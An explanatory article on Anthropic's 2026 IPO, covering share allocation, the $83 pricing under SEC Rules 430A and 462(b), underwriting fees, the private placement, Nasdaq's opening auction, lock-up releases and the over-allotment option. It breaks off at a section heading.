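About 1,200 institutions placed orders for Anthropic's shares, and more than half received none. Economía Digital's *Anthropic se estrena por todo lo alto* (2026) and CFi.CN both give these figures, but CFi.CN credits Bloomberg for them, so they may well have a single source. At SpaceX's IPO, about a third of the investors who placed orders received no shares.

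The size of the average order and the average allocation follow from these numbers:

- The 1,200 institutions ordered about $400 billion between them, or some $330 million each.
- Individuals received less than 20% of the shares, which left the institutions with more than 784 million, worth at least $65 billion.
- Fewer than 600 institutions shared that amount, so those that received anything averaged more than $108 million.

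How much of their orders the successful half of institutions received depends on the size of the orders that the banks rejected. If the rejected orders made up half of the $400 billion, the remaining institutions received about a third of what they had asked for. If the rejected orders made up only a tenth, they received 18%. The second figure is probably closer, because a handful of giant orders accounted for so much of the total. An investor who ordered $10 billion was asking for 12% of the enlarged sale, and at the average rate would have received about $1.6 billion.

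Bankers told prospective investors before the close that Anthropic would give priority to its existing backers. This means new investors received less than the average suggests.

The banks also favored American investors. People familiar with the allocations told Bloomberg that many orders from outside the United States received no shares and that Europeans fared especially badly. Christophe Pouchoy, who manages a technology fund at the French firm La Financière de l'Échiquier, said European investors always struggle to get shares in American IPOs, particularly when a deal is this popular. He said the great majority of these investors received none.

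Bloomberg reported on 13 November that the banks had turned away orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong. Some of its sources said this was partly because of ITAR, the American controls on trade in defense technology. Some Chinese investors looked for a way around the refusal, in one case through a trust in the British Virgin Islands.

It is unclear whether the reported totals included rejected orders from China. If they did, the multiples somewhat overstate demand from investors who could buy.

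### The retail share

According to Bercea, the final prospectus showed that individuals in the United States and other countries combined were allocated less than the maximum of 20% of the shares. That is less than 196 million shares, or $16.3 billion at the offer price. The prospectus does not give the exact number.

Individuals placed about a fifth of the orders by value and could receive up to 20% of the shares, so they could do about as well as the institutions. The full 20% would have filled about 16% of their orders, the same as the overall average.

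Companies sell shares to individuals partly because many are customers and because it spreads the ownership of the stock. Individuals may also pay more. In October, when the idea of a large retail allocation first came up, a PitchBook analyst described retail money as "less sensitive to price", Dina reported. An individual who wants a few shares of a famous company rarely sets a price limit or builds a financial model first. With close to $100 billion of such orders, the banks could be more confident about pricing the shares above $78.

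American customers could apply through brokers including Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, Trade-PMR, SoFi and Morgan Stanley's E\*TRADE. Each broker received a block of shares and divided it among its customers under its own rules, so two people who asked for the same number of shares through different brokers could receive quite different amounts. Anthropic warned on its IPO website that no one was guaranteed shares, and that customers would find out on the first day of trading whether they had received any.

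Robinhood spread its shares widely. Its chief brokerage officer, Steven Quirk, said the company had received a good allocation, though its customers had wanted far more. He said every customer who wanted Anthropic stock got at least one share, which was worth $83. Robinhood may have filled small orders completely, and it may have given a single share to someone who had asked for a hundred.

The prospectus described no directed share program, which companies often use to reserve some IPO shares for employees, customers, or friends and family of management. Without one, these people had to apply for shares like everyone else.

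Anthropic also offered shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and some countries of the European Economic Area. This was unusual, because American companies can avoid most local rules on public offerings by selling only to professional investors abroad. In Europe, small investors in several countries could apply for shares in the IPO, while most professional fund managers received none. Anthropic did not plan to list the stock on an exchange in any of these countries, so buyers there would have to trade it on Nasdaq.

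### Reselling the shares

The lock-up did not cover shares bought in the IPO, so investors could sell them as soon as trading began.

Banks and brokers discourage quick sales, known as flipping, in less formal ways. A bank may give fewer shares in the next IPO to funds that sold on the first morning. Retail brokers commonly bar customers from later IPOs for a while if they sell within the first few weeks. These penalties do little to deter someone who has a large profit and no particular interest in the next IPO.

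Some investors arranged to resell shares before they knew how many they would receive. On 10 November, Bloomberg reported that the brokerage JonesTrading was marketing a block of up to $500 million of IPO stock for the offer price plus a fee of 3% to 5%. At the $83 offer price, a buyer would have paid between $85.49 and $87.15 a share. The seller would have earned a small, safe profit of $2.49 to $4.15 a share but given up most of the stock's $14.17 first-day rise.

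Those terms suggest that, when the roadshow began, at least some holders did not count on a large jump in the share price. The terms also gave investors another reason to inflate their orders, since they could pass any surplus shares to somebody else for a fee. Anthropic said it did not recognize share transfers it had not approved, so buyers of such blocks risked not getting what they had paid for.

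Several cryptocurrency platforms also offered digital tokens that track the share price, but this depended on the platforms obtaining enough shares. Binance Wallet could not meet demand for its Anthropic offering and promised customers refunds and free tokens, according to *Crypto platform's plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO* (Grigera Naón, 2026). A similar plan had failed at SpaceX's IPO in June.

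## How the price became $83 and the sale grew to 980 million shares

Investors had ordered about six times the shares on offer, which let Anthropic and its lead banks both raise the price and enlarge the sale on 18 November. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (Compton, 2026) reported the price from an unnamed source at about 5 p.m. New York time, an hour after the stock market closed. Anthropic confirmed the price and the larger number of shares that evening.

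### A higher price or more shares

Existing shareholders generally prefer a higher price, as long as it doesn't drive buyers away, because the company raises more money without issuing more shares. At $83 instead of $78, the original 825 million shares would have raised $68.5 billion instead of $64.4 billion. A higher offer price leaves new investors with a smaller gain at any given market price. At the first day's close of $97.17, shares sold at $78 would have returned 24.6%, compared with 17.1% for shares sold at $83.

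Selling more shares would have raised more money. At $78, 980 million shares would have brought in $76.4 billion. The drawback is dilution, meaning each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. The 155 million added shares were about 1.2% of the 13.22 billion outstanding after the IPO, so someone who would have owned 1% of Anthropic under the original terms owned about 0.988%. That person is not necessarily poorer, because the company also has the cash from the sale. Dilution costs existing holders money only if the company sells shares for less than they are worth.

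A bigger sale also tends to reduce the first-day return, but less directly. Investors who receive more of the shares they ordered have less reason to buy on the exchange the next morning, and more shares are available for others to buy. Nobody can measure this effect for a single IPO because there is no smaller sale to compare it with.

Compared with the top of the original range, the sale grew by $16.99 billion. That increase has three parts:

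- Selling 155 million more shares at $78 accounts for $12.09 billion.
- Charging $5 more for the original 825 million shares accounts for $4.13 billion.
- Charging $5 more for the added shares accounts for the remaining $0.78 billion.

Over 70% of the extra money came from selling more stock at the old maximum price. To raise $81.34 billion from the original 825 million shares, Anthropic would have had to charge $98.59 each, slightly more than the next day's closing price. Few sellers would try that price while buyers could still withdraw, and Anthropic had a lot of computing to pay for.

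### The old and new terms

The old terms in this table are from the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 17 November, one day before pricing:

| | 17 November | 18 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 | Up 12% from the $74 midpoint, 6% from the top |
| New shares from Anthropic | 801,351,354 | 956,351,354 | Up 155,000,000 |
| Co-founders' shares | 23,648,646 | 23,648,646 | None |
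| Total shares | 825,000,000 | 980,000,000 | Up 19% |
| Over-allotment option | 123,750,000 | 147,000,000 | Up 23,250,000 |
| Value of the sale, without the option | $57.75 billion to $64.35 billion | $81.34 billion | Up 26% from the maximum |

Anthropic issued all of the shares added to the main sale, so it received all the money they raised. The co-founders' part of the sale fell from 2.9% to 2.4%, but the higher price still brought each of them about $30 million more than the midpoint would have. They could easily have found buyers for more stock, but investors might have worried if the people who run the company had increased their selling at the last minute.

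The over-allotment option grew only because it was 15% of a larger number.

### Why $83

According to the law firm Cooley's guide for companies going public, *final changes the upsizing or downsizing handbook* (2025), the underwriters agree on the price and size with the company's managers and its pricing committee in the short period between the SEC's approval and the confirmation of orders. Anthropic and its banks did not publish their reasons for choosing $83 over nearby prices.

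One possible reason is that they were aiming for the $1.5 trillion valuation that newspapers had been reporting as the target. On the fully diluted count, $83 was the lowest whole-dollar price that met it, since $82 gives $1.49 trillion. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) includes the valuation in its headline.

This may be a coincidence. The banks could have reached the same price by working through the order book until the funds they most wanted as shareholders began to drop out.

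The main change between 10 and 18 November was that Anthropic and its banks had seen investors' orders for the shares. Compton attributed the price to strong demand for the Claude models and for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That demand helps explain why investors wanted the stock, but customers were already buying those products when Anthropic set the range at $70 to $78. A rising stock market does not explain the increase either, since American indexes hit seven-month lows the day after pricing.

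### The rules on last-minute changes

When the SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective, the prospectus still listed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Two SEC rules allow a company to change these terms without another review. Both set a limit of 20% of the "maximum aggregate offering price", which is the largest dollar amount of stock the company registered, as listed in its SEC filing fee table. However, the two rules count different things toward that limit.

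Under Rule 430A, a company may leave the price out of its registration statement and supply it in the final prospectus, which it must file within two business days of pricing. The final prospectus may also depart freely from the published price range and number of shares if the changes in price and volume together make up "no more than a 20% change in the maximum aggregate offering price", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations.

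Rule 462(b) covers extra shares. A company cannot publicly sell shares that it has not registered, and guidance from the staff of the SEC (2021) requires a new registration statement for added shares, however few there are. Ordinarily the company would then have to wait for the SEC to declare that statement effective. Under Rule 462(b), a short statement takes effect as soon as the company files it, provided that:

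- the shares are of the same class as those in the earlier statement;
- the company files before the banks send investors confirmation of their orders;
- the added shares, at their new price, represent "no more than 20% of the maximum aggregate offering price" in the earlier statement.

These conditions are in the government's online edition of the regulations, eCFR's *Immediate effectiveness of certain registration statements and post-effective amendments*.

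Anthropic filed a Rule 462(b) statement for the additional shares on 18 November, and it took effect the same day. A company that prices its IPO after the market closes has until 10 p.m. Eastern time to file this statement, according to Cooley. The filing needs the auditors' consent and a legal opinion that the new shares are valid, so lawyers who expect strong demand prepare both in advance.

The banks must also make sure investors know about any important change before confirming orders. Sellers can be liable if what they have told investors by then is materially misleading. The banks can explain a simple change orally, but a complicated one may need a written supplement or even a revised prospectus, which could delay the sale.

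### Did the 20% limit set the size?

The amended prospectus of 17 November covered 825 million shares and an option on another 123.75 million, or 948.75 million in all. At $78 each, those shares were worth $74.00 billion. If Anthropic registered exactly that amount, Rule 462(b) allowed it to add stock worth a fifth of it:

948.75 million × $78 × 20% = $14.801 billion

The enlarged sale added 155 million shares, and the larger option another 23.25 million. At the new price, these were worth:

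178.25 million × $83 = $14.795 billion

Anthropic had used 99.96% of its allowance, leaving $5.75 million, enough for about 69,000 more shares. Selling 981 million shares at $83, with the option increased to match, would have exceeded the allowance, as would selling 980 million shares at $84.

A company is unlikely to come that close to a limit by accident. Anthropic and its banks most likely chose the price first and then sold the largest round number of shares that the rule allowed. They had orders for roughly 6 billion shares, so there were enough buyers for the extra stock.

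The calculation assumes that Anthropic's filing-fee table registered a number of shares at a maximum price. A company can instead register only a total dollar amount. Cooley recommends the first method, under Rule 457(a), to companies that expect to raise the price, because then only the added shares count toward the limit in Rule 462(b). Under the second method, Rule 457(o), the entire increase in the deal's value counts. For Anthropic, that increase was $19.54 billion including the option, far more than Rule 462(b) allowed.

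Since Anthropic used Rule 462(b), it probably registered some shares. It could also have registered more stock than the prospectus cover described, in which case the true limit was higher and the close match is a coincidence.

The limit does not explain why the price stopped at $83. At $84, the rule would have permitted slightly fewer shares, about 978 million, but the sale would have raised $82.2 billion, almost $1 billion more.

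#### The stricter test in Rule 430A

Anthropic's new terms exceeded the 20% threshold in Rule 430A. Including the option, the maximum value of the deal rose 26%, from $74.00 billion to $93.54 billion, and the increase was also 26% without the option. To stay within 20% at a price of $83, Anthropic could have sold only about 930 million shares in the main sale, 50 million fewer than it did.

Companies that stay below this threshold can put the new terms in the final prospectus, even if the change is important. They may exceed it, but according to the SEC staff, they must then amend the registration statement if the new terms materially change what they had disclosed before. The SEC would have to declare the amendment effective, which would delay the IPO.

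When the offering closed, Anthropic named two registration statements, the original and the Rule 462(b) filing, and mentioned no later amendment. Its lawyers presumably concluded that the change was not material, which seems reasonable. A change in size can be material if it alters a company's plans or its ability to pay its bills. Another $17 billion made Anthropic somewhat safer, but it was small beside the company's existing cash and computing commitments.

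#### Why Anthropic did not change the terms earlier

Until the SEC declared the registration statement effective, Anthropic could have amended it to show a higher price range or more shares. Doing so would also have raised the base for the 20% calculation. The company filed an amendment on 17 November, when its bankers were already guiding investors to the top of the range or above, but kept the old terms.

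Raising just the top of the range, to $83, would have increased the limit for the main sale only from 980 million shares to 990 million. To sell many more than that, Anthropic would have had to put a larger number of shares in the amendment.

Cooley gives several reasons why companies often avoid such amendments. The auditors must give a new consent, and the SEC may have further comments. While the company waits, the market can fall or investors can change their minds. An amendment also reveals the company's thinking on price, which it may not want to do until the order book is complete. But a higher range can attract investors by showing that demand is strong.

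Anthropic's bankers had already sent that message through their guidance and the press. Technology stocks had crashed less than two weeks earlier, so the company had good reason not to risk a delay for a somewhat larger sale.

### Fees and net proceeds

The underwriters' discount was $0.56122 a share, or about $550 million in total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026), which took the figures from the final prospectus. The banks therefore paid the sellers about $82.44 for each share and resold it for $83.

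| Seller | Shares | Value at $83 | Underwriters' discount | Proceeds after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 956,351,354 | $79.38 billion | $536.7 million | $78.84 billion |
| Co-founders | 23,648,646 | $1.96 billion | $13.3 million | $1.95 billion |
| Total | 980,000,000 | $81.34 billion | $550.0 million | $80.79 billion |

The last column does not subtract Anthropic's other costs, such as lawyers and auditors.

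The discount per share isn't a round number because it is $550 million divided by 980 million shares. The company and the banks evidently agreed on a round total. If they did so before pricing, the banks earned nothing extra for getting a higher price or selling more shares.

The fee was 0.68% of the sale, almost the same as the 0.67% that SpaceX paid in June. Banks can charge up to 7% on smaller IPOs, a rate that would have meant a $5.7 billion fee on Anthropic's sale. Large companies can negotiate much lower rates because the banks' work does not grow in proportion to the money raised, and because every bank wants to take part. Even so, the deal paid roughly 30 to 40 times the commissions of a typical IPO, according to Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*).

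Each underwriting bank commits to buy some of the shares and is paid roughly in proportion. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each took 20.5%, or 200.9 million shares, and each earned about $113 million. Chittum estimated fees of about $55 million each for JPMorgan and Citigroup, which took 10% each, and $16.5 million for Bank of America, which took 3%. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that the banks learned their allocations only shortly before pricing.

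The fee was about $200,000 less than the $550.2 million that banks earned from Visa's IPO in 2008. Chittum expected it to pass Visa's if the banks used their over-allotment option, but the prospectus set no underwriting discount on the option shares, so they did not add to the fee.

### The $26 billion private sale

Seven technology companies bought a combined 313,253,007 Class N shares at the offer price alongside the IPO: Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, which belongs to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

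The purchases add up to $26 billion, less $419. The buyers had clearly committed to spend fixed amounts, and the price determined how many shares they received. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reported the same total a week before pricing. At the $74 midpoint, $26 billion would have bought about 351 million shares. The higher price meant Anthropic created about 38 million fewer shares, which offset about a quarter of the dilution from enlarging the public sale.

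Under the other terms in the 10 November filing, the private sale would go ahead only if the IPO did, and at the IPO price. Each company was responsible only for its own purchase. Google's purchase counted partly toward investments it had already promised, so not all of the $26 billion was a new commitment.

The $81.3 billion figure excludes the private sale of Class N shares because it covers only the Class A shares that the underwriters sold to the public. Anthropic did not register the Class N shares with the SEC for that sale, and ordinary investors could not apply for them. Class N shares do not trade on Nasdaq, but they generally become Class A shares if the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. The main public sale and the private sale together raised $107.3 billion, of which $105.4 billion went to Anthropic before fees.

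The seven companies' willingness to pay $83 is weak evidence that the shares were worth that much. They agreed to pay the price other investors set, and they had business reasons to invest. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google, among others, and pays Google and Microsoft fees to sell access to Claude through their cloud services. It will probably spend some of the $26 billion on the buyers' own chips and computing.

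## The opening auction and the first day of trading

Dario and Daniela Amodei rang Nasdaq's opening bell with Anthropic staff on Thursday 19 November, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). The exchange's other stocks began trading at the bell at 9:30 a.m., but Anthropic's did not trade until 11:50 a.m.

### Why the shares did not trade at 9:30

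A new stock has no previous closing price to guide its first trade. For a stock that is already listed, overnight news usually moves the price by a few percent at most from the previous close, and a short auction at 9:30 sets the opening price. The offer price is a poor substitute for a previous close because the company and its banks chose it privately. In Anthropic's case, investors had also ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer at that price.

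Holders and buyers need time as well. Many individuals learned only that morning whether they had received any shares. Funds that had received a fraction of their order had to decide whether to buy the rest at a higher price, and how much more to pay. If trading had begun when the bell rang, a few fast traders would have set the first prices, which could have jumped by several dollars between trades.

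Nasdaq used to open new listings without an auction to set the price. *IPO Price Discovery* (2024), an academic study of these openings, describes a short window in which only market makers could enter quotes. Market makers are firms that offer to buy and sell a stock throughout the day and earn the difference between the two prices. Other investors could not see what was happening. Nasdaq introduced the IPO cross so that the opening price would reflect supply and demand from everyone.

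### How the auction works

Brokers and trading firms can enter orders for the auction from 4:00 a.m., according to *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing*, a Federal Register notice about the exchange's rules. They can use market orders, which trade at whatever price the auction produces, or limit orders, which set the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will take.

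As the scheduled start approaches, Nasdaq begins what it calls the Display Only Period, during which it publishes a provisional auction result every second (Nasdaq, 2025). The main figure is the indicative price, at which orders would match if the auction took place at that moment. Traders can respond by adding or canceling orders. If the indicative price is $115, a fund willing to sell at $110 has a reason to enter a sell order, which tends to push the price down.

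The price indications published before trading opens give outsiders a much better view of demand than they had during the roadshow, when only the banks could see the order book. Early indications can be misleading, though, because traders may cancel their orders before any shares change hands.

The next stage, the Pre-Launch Period, has no fixed length. Orders and indicative prices continue as before until the lead bank tells Nasdaq that the stock is ready. Nasdaq's system then calculates the current indicative price, which the rules call the "Expected Price". If the bank still wants to go ahead, the system checks that the auction would fill every market order and that its final price would differ from the Expected Price by no more than a small margin the bank chose beforehand. If either check fails, the Pre-Launch Period continues. Otherwise the auction takes place and ordinary trading follows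 at once.

### An example with six orders

Suppose an invented company has sold shares in its IPO at $20. The next morning, three investors want to buy and three want to sell:

| Investor | Order | Shares | Acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy | 300 | Any |
| B | Buy | 400 | $30 or less |
| C | Buy | 600 | $27 or less |
| D | Sell | 300 | $22 or more |
| E | Sell | 400 | $25 or more |
| F | Sell | 500 | $27 or more |

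For each possible price, the system adds up the shares that buyers would take and the shares that sellers would part with. The smaller total is the number that can trade:

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares for sale | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | 1,300 | 300 | 300 |
| $25 | 1,300 | 700 | 700 |
| $27 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| $30 | 700 | 1,200 | 700 |
| $31 | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |

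The opening price is $27, because more shares can trade there than at any other price. Everyone who trades gets that price. B would have paid $30 and saves $3 a share, while D would have accepted $22 and receives $5 more. C gets only 500 of the 600 shares, because the auction fills the higher bids first.

If several prices would match the same number of shares, the system selects the one that leaves the fewest shares unmatched. Nasdaq applies the same two tests, in the same order, in its daily opening and closing auctions.

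The auction also fills the orders of the most eager buyers. When ordinary trading starts, A and B already have their shares, and the only order left is C's, to buy 100 shares at $27. Another holder who then wants to sell 500 shares immediately can sell 100 at $27 but has to find buyers for the other 400, probably at lower prices. A stock can therefore fall right after its auction without any news, if more sellers than buyers arrive once the auction is over.

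### The lead bank's control over timing

The lead bank chooses when trading opens but cannot dictate the opening price. Its timing still matters because the indicative price can move a good deal over a morning. According to *IPO Price Discovery*, underwriters decide when to release a stock using both the activity before the opening and their own order book. The order book gives them an advantage over others watching the indicative price because it shows which funds asked for far more shares than they received and may still want to buy.

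According to the study, a disorderly start can damage the reputations and finances of the exchange and the underwriters, so both have reason to wait until the price has settled. But a long wait exposes the opening price to changes in the wider market. On 19 November the market was up after the open and down sharply by the close, so Anthropic's stock would probably have opened lower if it had been released a few hours later.

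### 19 November by the clock

Grey markets, where people trade on the expected price of a stock before it is listed, had pointed to a gain of 27%, Constantin reported. That would have been a price of about $105. The opening auction set a higher price, $111.50, just before noon, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

About $15 billion of stock changed hands in the first minute of trading, roughly twice as much as in SpaceX's first minute in June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The shares rose as high as $114.99, CBS News reported, but were at about $107 by midday and near $97 within roughly half an hour of the opening.

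| Time in New York | Price | Compared with the $83 offer price | Compared with the $111.50 opening price |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 11:50 a.m. | $111.50 | +34.3% | – |
| Day's high | $114.99 | +38.5% | +3.1% |
| About noon | About $107 | +29% | −4% |
| About 12:20 p.m. | Near $97 | +17% | −13% |
| 2:20 p.m. | About $95 | +14% | −15% |
| 4:00 p.m. (close) | $97.17 | +17.1% | −12.9% |
| After hours | $92.60 | +11.6% | −17.0% |

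Almost all of the day's fall therefore came in the first half hour. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the shares dropped well below $100 within minutes and then stabilized around $97. The lowest regular-session price in these accounts is $95, in the early afternoon, although the stock may have traded slightly lower.

An investor who bought at $83 and kept the shares was up 17.1% at the close, half the gain available at the opening. If those who bought in the first minute paid about $111.50 on average, their $15 billion of stock had lost roughly $1.9 billion by 4 p.m.

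SpaceX's shares ended their first day with a similar gain, but they rose after the opening instead of falling. They opened 11% above the offer price and closed 19% above it, so people who bought at the opening had made about 7% by the close.

### How many shares holders could sell

Most of Anthropic's stock could not trade on 19 November. Of about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, 5.64 billion were Class N shares, which are not listed on Nasdaq. The other 7.73 billion were Class A, and the lock-up covered most of them.

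The final prospectus lifted the lock-up on the first trading day for directors and officers other than the founders, and for current and former employees and consultants, who could together sell up to 315 million Class A shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found this exception in the prospectus's section on shares eligible for future sale. These shares were almost a third as many as in the main IPO and were worth $35 billion at the opening price.

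Such early sales let employees turn some of their stock into cash. They also put more shares on the market when demand is likely to be highest, which should make the opening price less extreme.

Adding these shares to those from the IPO gives the largest possible free float on the first day:

| Source of shares | Number | Part of all shares outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Main IPO | 980 million | 7.3% |
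| Over-allotment option | 147 million | 1.1% |
| Early release from the lock-up | Up to 315 million | 2.4% |
| Total | Up to 1,442 million | 10.8% |

The second row assumes that the banks had already given investors the option shares.

MarketWatch could not yet tell how many of the 315 million shares the holders sold. Directors and senior officers must report their trades to the SEC, so some information usually comes out within days. Ordinary employees don't have to report theirs, and they probably held much more of this stock.

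Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had a combined $232 billion in stock and stock awards, according to Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026). EconoTimes put the average at about $43.9 million before deductions. People with so much of their wealth in one company often want to sell some of it, even if they believe in the business.

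The limit was still small compared with what current employees owned. At $83 a share, their $232 billion of stock was about 2.8 billion shares. Even if they had used the whole allowance, leaving nothing for former employees, consultants or directors, they would have sold only about 11% of their shares.

#### The later releases

More shares come out of the lock-up on a published schedule:

| Date | Additional shares that holders may sell |
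|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | About 1.7 billion |

The number of shares that holders are free to sell will rise from 1.127 billion in the IPO to about 2.75 billion by 2 February. The shares released after the IPO include Class N shares. More shares will be released after each set of quarterly results until the lock-up has ended for everyone.

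Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch analysis, thinks this supply could hold down the share price over the next year, because prices generally fall when supply rises. But the prospectus gave the release dates before trading began on Nasdaq. Buyers on 19 November who expected the releases to push the price down should already have offered less, and if enough of them did, the later releases need not cause much of a fall.

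The argument is more convincing for what buyers could not know in advance. They knew from the prospectus how many shares insiders could sell on the first day, but in the auction they had to guess how many insiders would sell and at what price.

### What the trading volume means

Traders bought and sold 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, by MarketWatch's count. That equals 87% of the 980 million shares in the main IPO, which might suggest nearly everyone who received shares sold them at once.

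A share is counted in the trading volume each time it is sold, which can happen many times in an afternoon. Suppose a mutual fund sells 1,000 shares to a market maker, which sells them to a day trader, who sells them an hour later to a pension fund. These trades add 3,000 shares to the volume, although the mutual fund is the only original holder that sold, and it sold 1,000.

A rough formula connects the two numbers:

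shares sold by original holders = volume ÷ average number of times each of those shares changed hands

If each share sold by an original holder changed hands twice that day on average, counting the holder's own sale, original holders sold about 429 million shares, or 30% of the 1,442 million they could have sold. If the average was four, they sold about 214 million, or 15%. Nobody has published the average, but it must have been well above one, since market makers and short-term traders take part in much of the trading on any busy first day.

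The original holders in this calculation include employees and other insiders as well as IPO investors. Insiders could have sold up to 315 million shares, more than a third of the day's volume, so the volume is a poor guide to how many IPO investors resold their shares.

Press accounts gave the dollar value of trading in the first minute but not for the whole day. At prices between $95 and $114.99, 857 million shares would have cost between $81 billion and $99 billion. The total was probably in the lower half of that range, because the stock spent most of the session near $97. Investors therefore spent about as much on Anthropic's shares in four hours of trading as they had in the main IPO.

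### Why the price fell after the opening

The fall in the wider market is an obvious possible cause. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the stocks listed on the exchange, fell 2.3% that day, and Stan attributed the drop in American stocks to worries about the outlook for AI.

The timing does not fit very well, however. In an article published at 12:47 p.m., Constantin reported that the index was up more than 1% after the open. If that was still true then, Anthropic's shares had fallen to about $97 while the index was up, and roughly held that price as the index sank.

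Constantin's figure could also have been from earlier in the morning. If the index's whole move, from 1% up to 2.3% down, came after Anthropic started trading, the index fell about 3.3% in that time, a quarter of the 12.9% that Anthropic's shares lost between the opening and the close. A newly listed AI stock might well fall twice as much as the index on such a day, but that would still explain only about half of the loss.

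Constantin credited Anthropic's debut with lifting the market, and disappointment over the debut may itself have helped to bring the market back down. The order of events is consistent with this but does not prove it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before after reports about personal conduct, and Tangermann expected the affair to bring closer scrutiny of whether the industry had broken export laws. The affair may well have held the price down all day, but it is a poor explanation for a sudden fall at noon, because everyone who bought at $111.50 already knew about it.

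#### Sales by investors and employees

At first, only IPO investors, insiders and short sellers could sell shares. Short sellers sell borrowed stock, and shares are hard to borrow on the first day.

IPO investors had paid $83 a share the night before and could make $28.50 a share by selling in the opening auction at $111.50. That price already reflected the sell orders in the auction, so investors who sold afterward caused the later fall.

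Some of them had probably been waiting to see where the stock opened. Others may have found out late that they had shares, or hurried to sell once the price started to drop. Such quick resale is the most likely immediate cause of the fall, but there is no direct evidence of who was selling. Vanda Research projected that individuals would end the day as small net buyers, which suggests that the selling came mainly from funds and insiders.

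Sales by employees would have had the same effect on the price. The prospectus shows that employees could sell on a large scale, but there is no evidence yet that they did. Trading in the first minute came to $15 billion, or 135 million shares at about $111.50 each, so insiders cannot have sold even half of their 315 million shares in that minute, and IPO investors were surely selling then too.

#### An opening price that was too high

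The auction was large by most standards, and it may have been one of the largest openings for any new stock, since the first minute's $15 billion presumably includes it. Yet 135 million shares are only about 14% of those in the main IPO and 1% of all Anthropic's shares. A $2 trillion valuation can therefore depend on a small group of especially eager buyers and on how many holders have decided to sell by 11:50.

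This matters more when investors disagree widely about a company, because the optimists then bid far above everyone else. One commentator told CBS News that the jump and the volatility were unsurprising, given Anthropic's potential and the "wildly different opinions" about its profits. Once the most optimistic buyers have their shares, later sellers have to sell to people who think the company is worth less.

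Pre-opening prices give this explanation some support. The grey markets had pointed to about $105, and traders on the platform Liquid to about $94. The stock opened above both and closed between them. These markets are small, and their traders could not have known how the wider market would move that afternoon. Still, their prices suggest that $111.50 was unusually high from the start and that the stock then fell back to roughly what traders had expected.

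SpaceX's IPO is a reason not to put too much weight on the size of the auction. It had about half as much trading in its first minute, and its shares rose afterward. SpaceX also jumped less at the opening, which gave its IPO investors much less profit to take and left more room for the price to rise.

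## The underwriters' option on 147 million more shares

Underwriters normally allocate more stock than is being sold in the main IPO, and in this case they allocated 147 million more shares than Anthropic and its founders were selling. When trading began on 19 November, the underwriters still owed investors those shares and had 30 days to obtain them. They could buy them on the market or take them from Anthropic at $83 each under the over-allotment option. By the next morning they had taken all of them from Anthropic.

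Bankers call such an option a greenshoe, after the Green Shoe Manufacturing Company, whose share sale in the 1960s was the first to include one. The option gives the banks a reason to buy if a new stock falls below its offer price, and lets the company sell more shares if the stock does well.

### How the banks end up owing shares

On the evening of 18 November the banks had 980 million shares to sell. A 15% option let them allocate another 147 million, indistinguishable from the rest, for a total of 1,127 million.

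The banks were then short 147 million shares, meaning they had sold stock they still had to obtain. Investors were paying them $12.2 billion for it:

147 million × $83 = $12.201 billion

A short position is normally dangerous because the seller has to buy the shares eventually, and the price can rise without limit. The option removes that danger by requiring Anthropic to supply up to 147 million shares at the offer price, however high the stock climbs.

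If the stock had fallen to $75, the banks could have bought the 147 million shares on the market for $11.03 billion, delivered them to investors, and made a profit of $1.18 billion, which underwriters ordinarily keep. Their purchases would also have added $11 billion of demand to a falling market, which is how the option supports the price. Anthropic would have received no extra money and issued no extra shares, so the IPO total would have stayed at 980 million shares.

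At the first day's close of $97.17, buying the 147 million shares on the market would have cost the underwriters $14.28 billion, leaving them with a loss of $2.08 billion. Buying them from Anthropic cost $83 a share, the same price investors had paid.

| Market price | Cost of 147 million shares on the market | Banks' result if they buy on the market | Banks' result if they use the option |
|---|---|---|---|
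| $75.00 | $11.03 billion | $1.18 billion gain | Break even |
| $83.00 | $12.20 billion | Break even | Break even |
| $97.17 | $14.28 billion | $2.08 billion loss | Break even |
| $111.50 | $16.39 billion | $4.19 billion loss | Break even |

The table simplifies the first case. Buying 147 million shares would have pushed up the price, so the average cost would have been above $75. Banks defending an offer price also start buying close to it instead of waiting for a 10% drop, even though waiting could earn them more.

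The banks can also combine the two methods. If the stock had dipped to $82 for a few days, they might have bought 60 million shares at that price and taken the other 87 million from Anthropic once the price recovered. Anthropic would then have received $7.2 billion for the extra shares instead of $12.2 billion. A partial exercise is often a sign that the banks had to support the stock.

#### No fee on the extra shares

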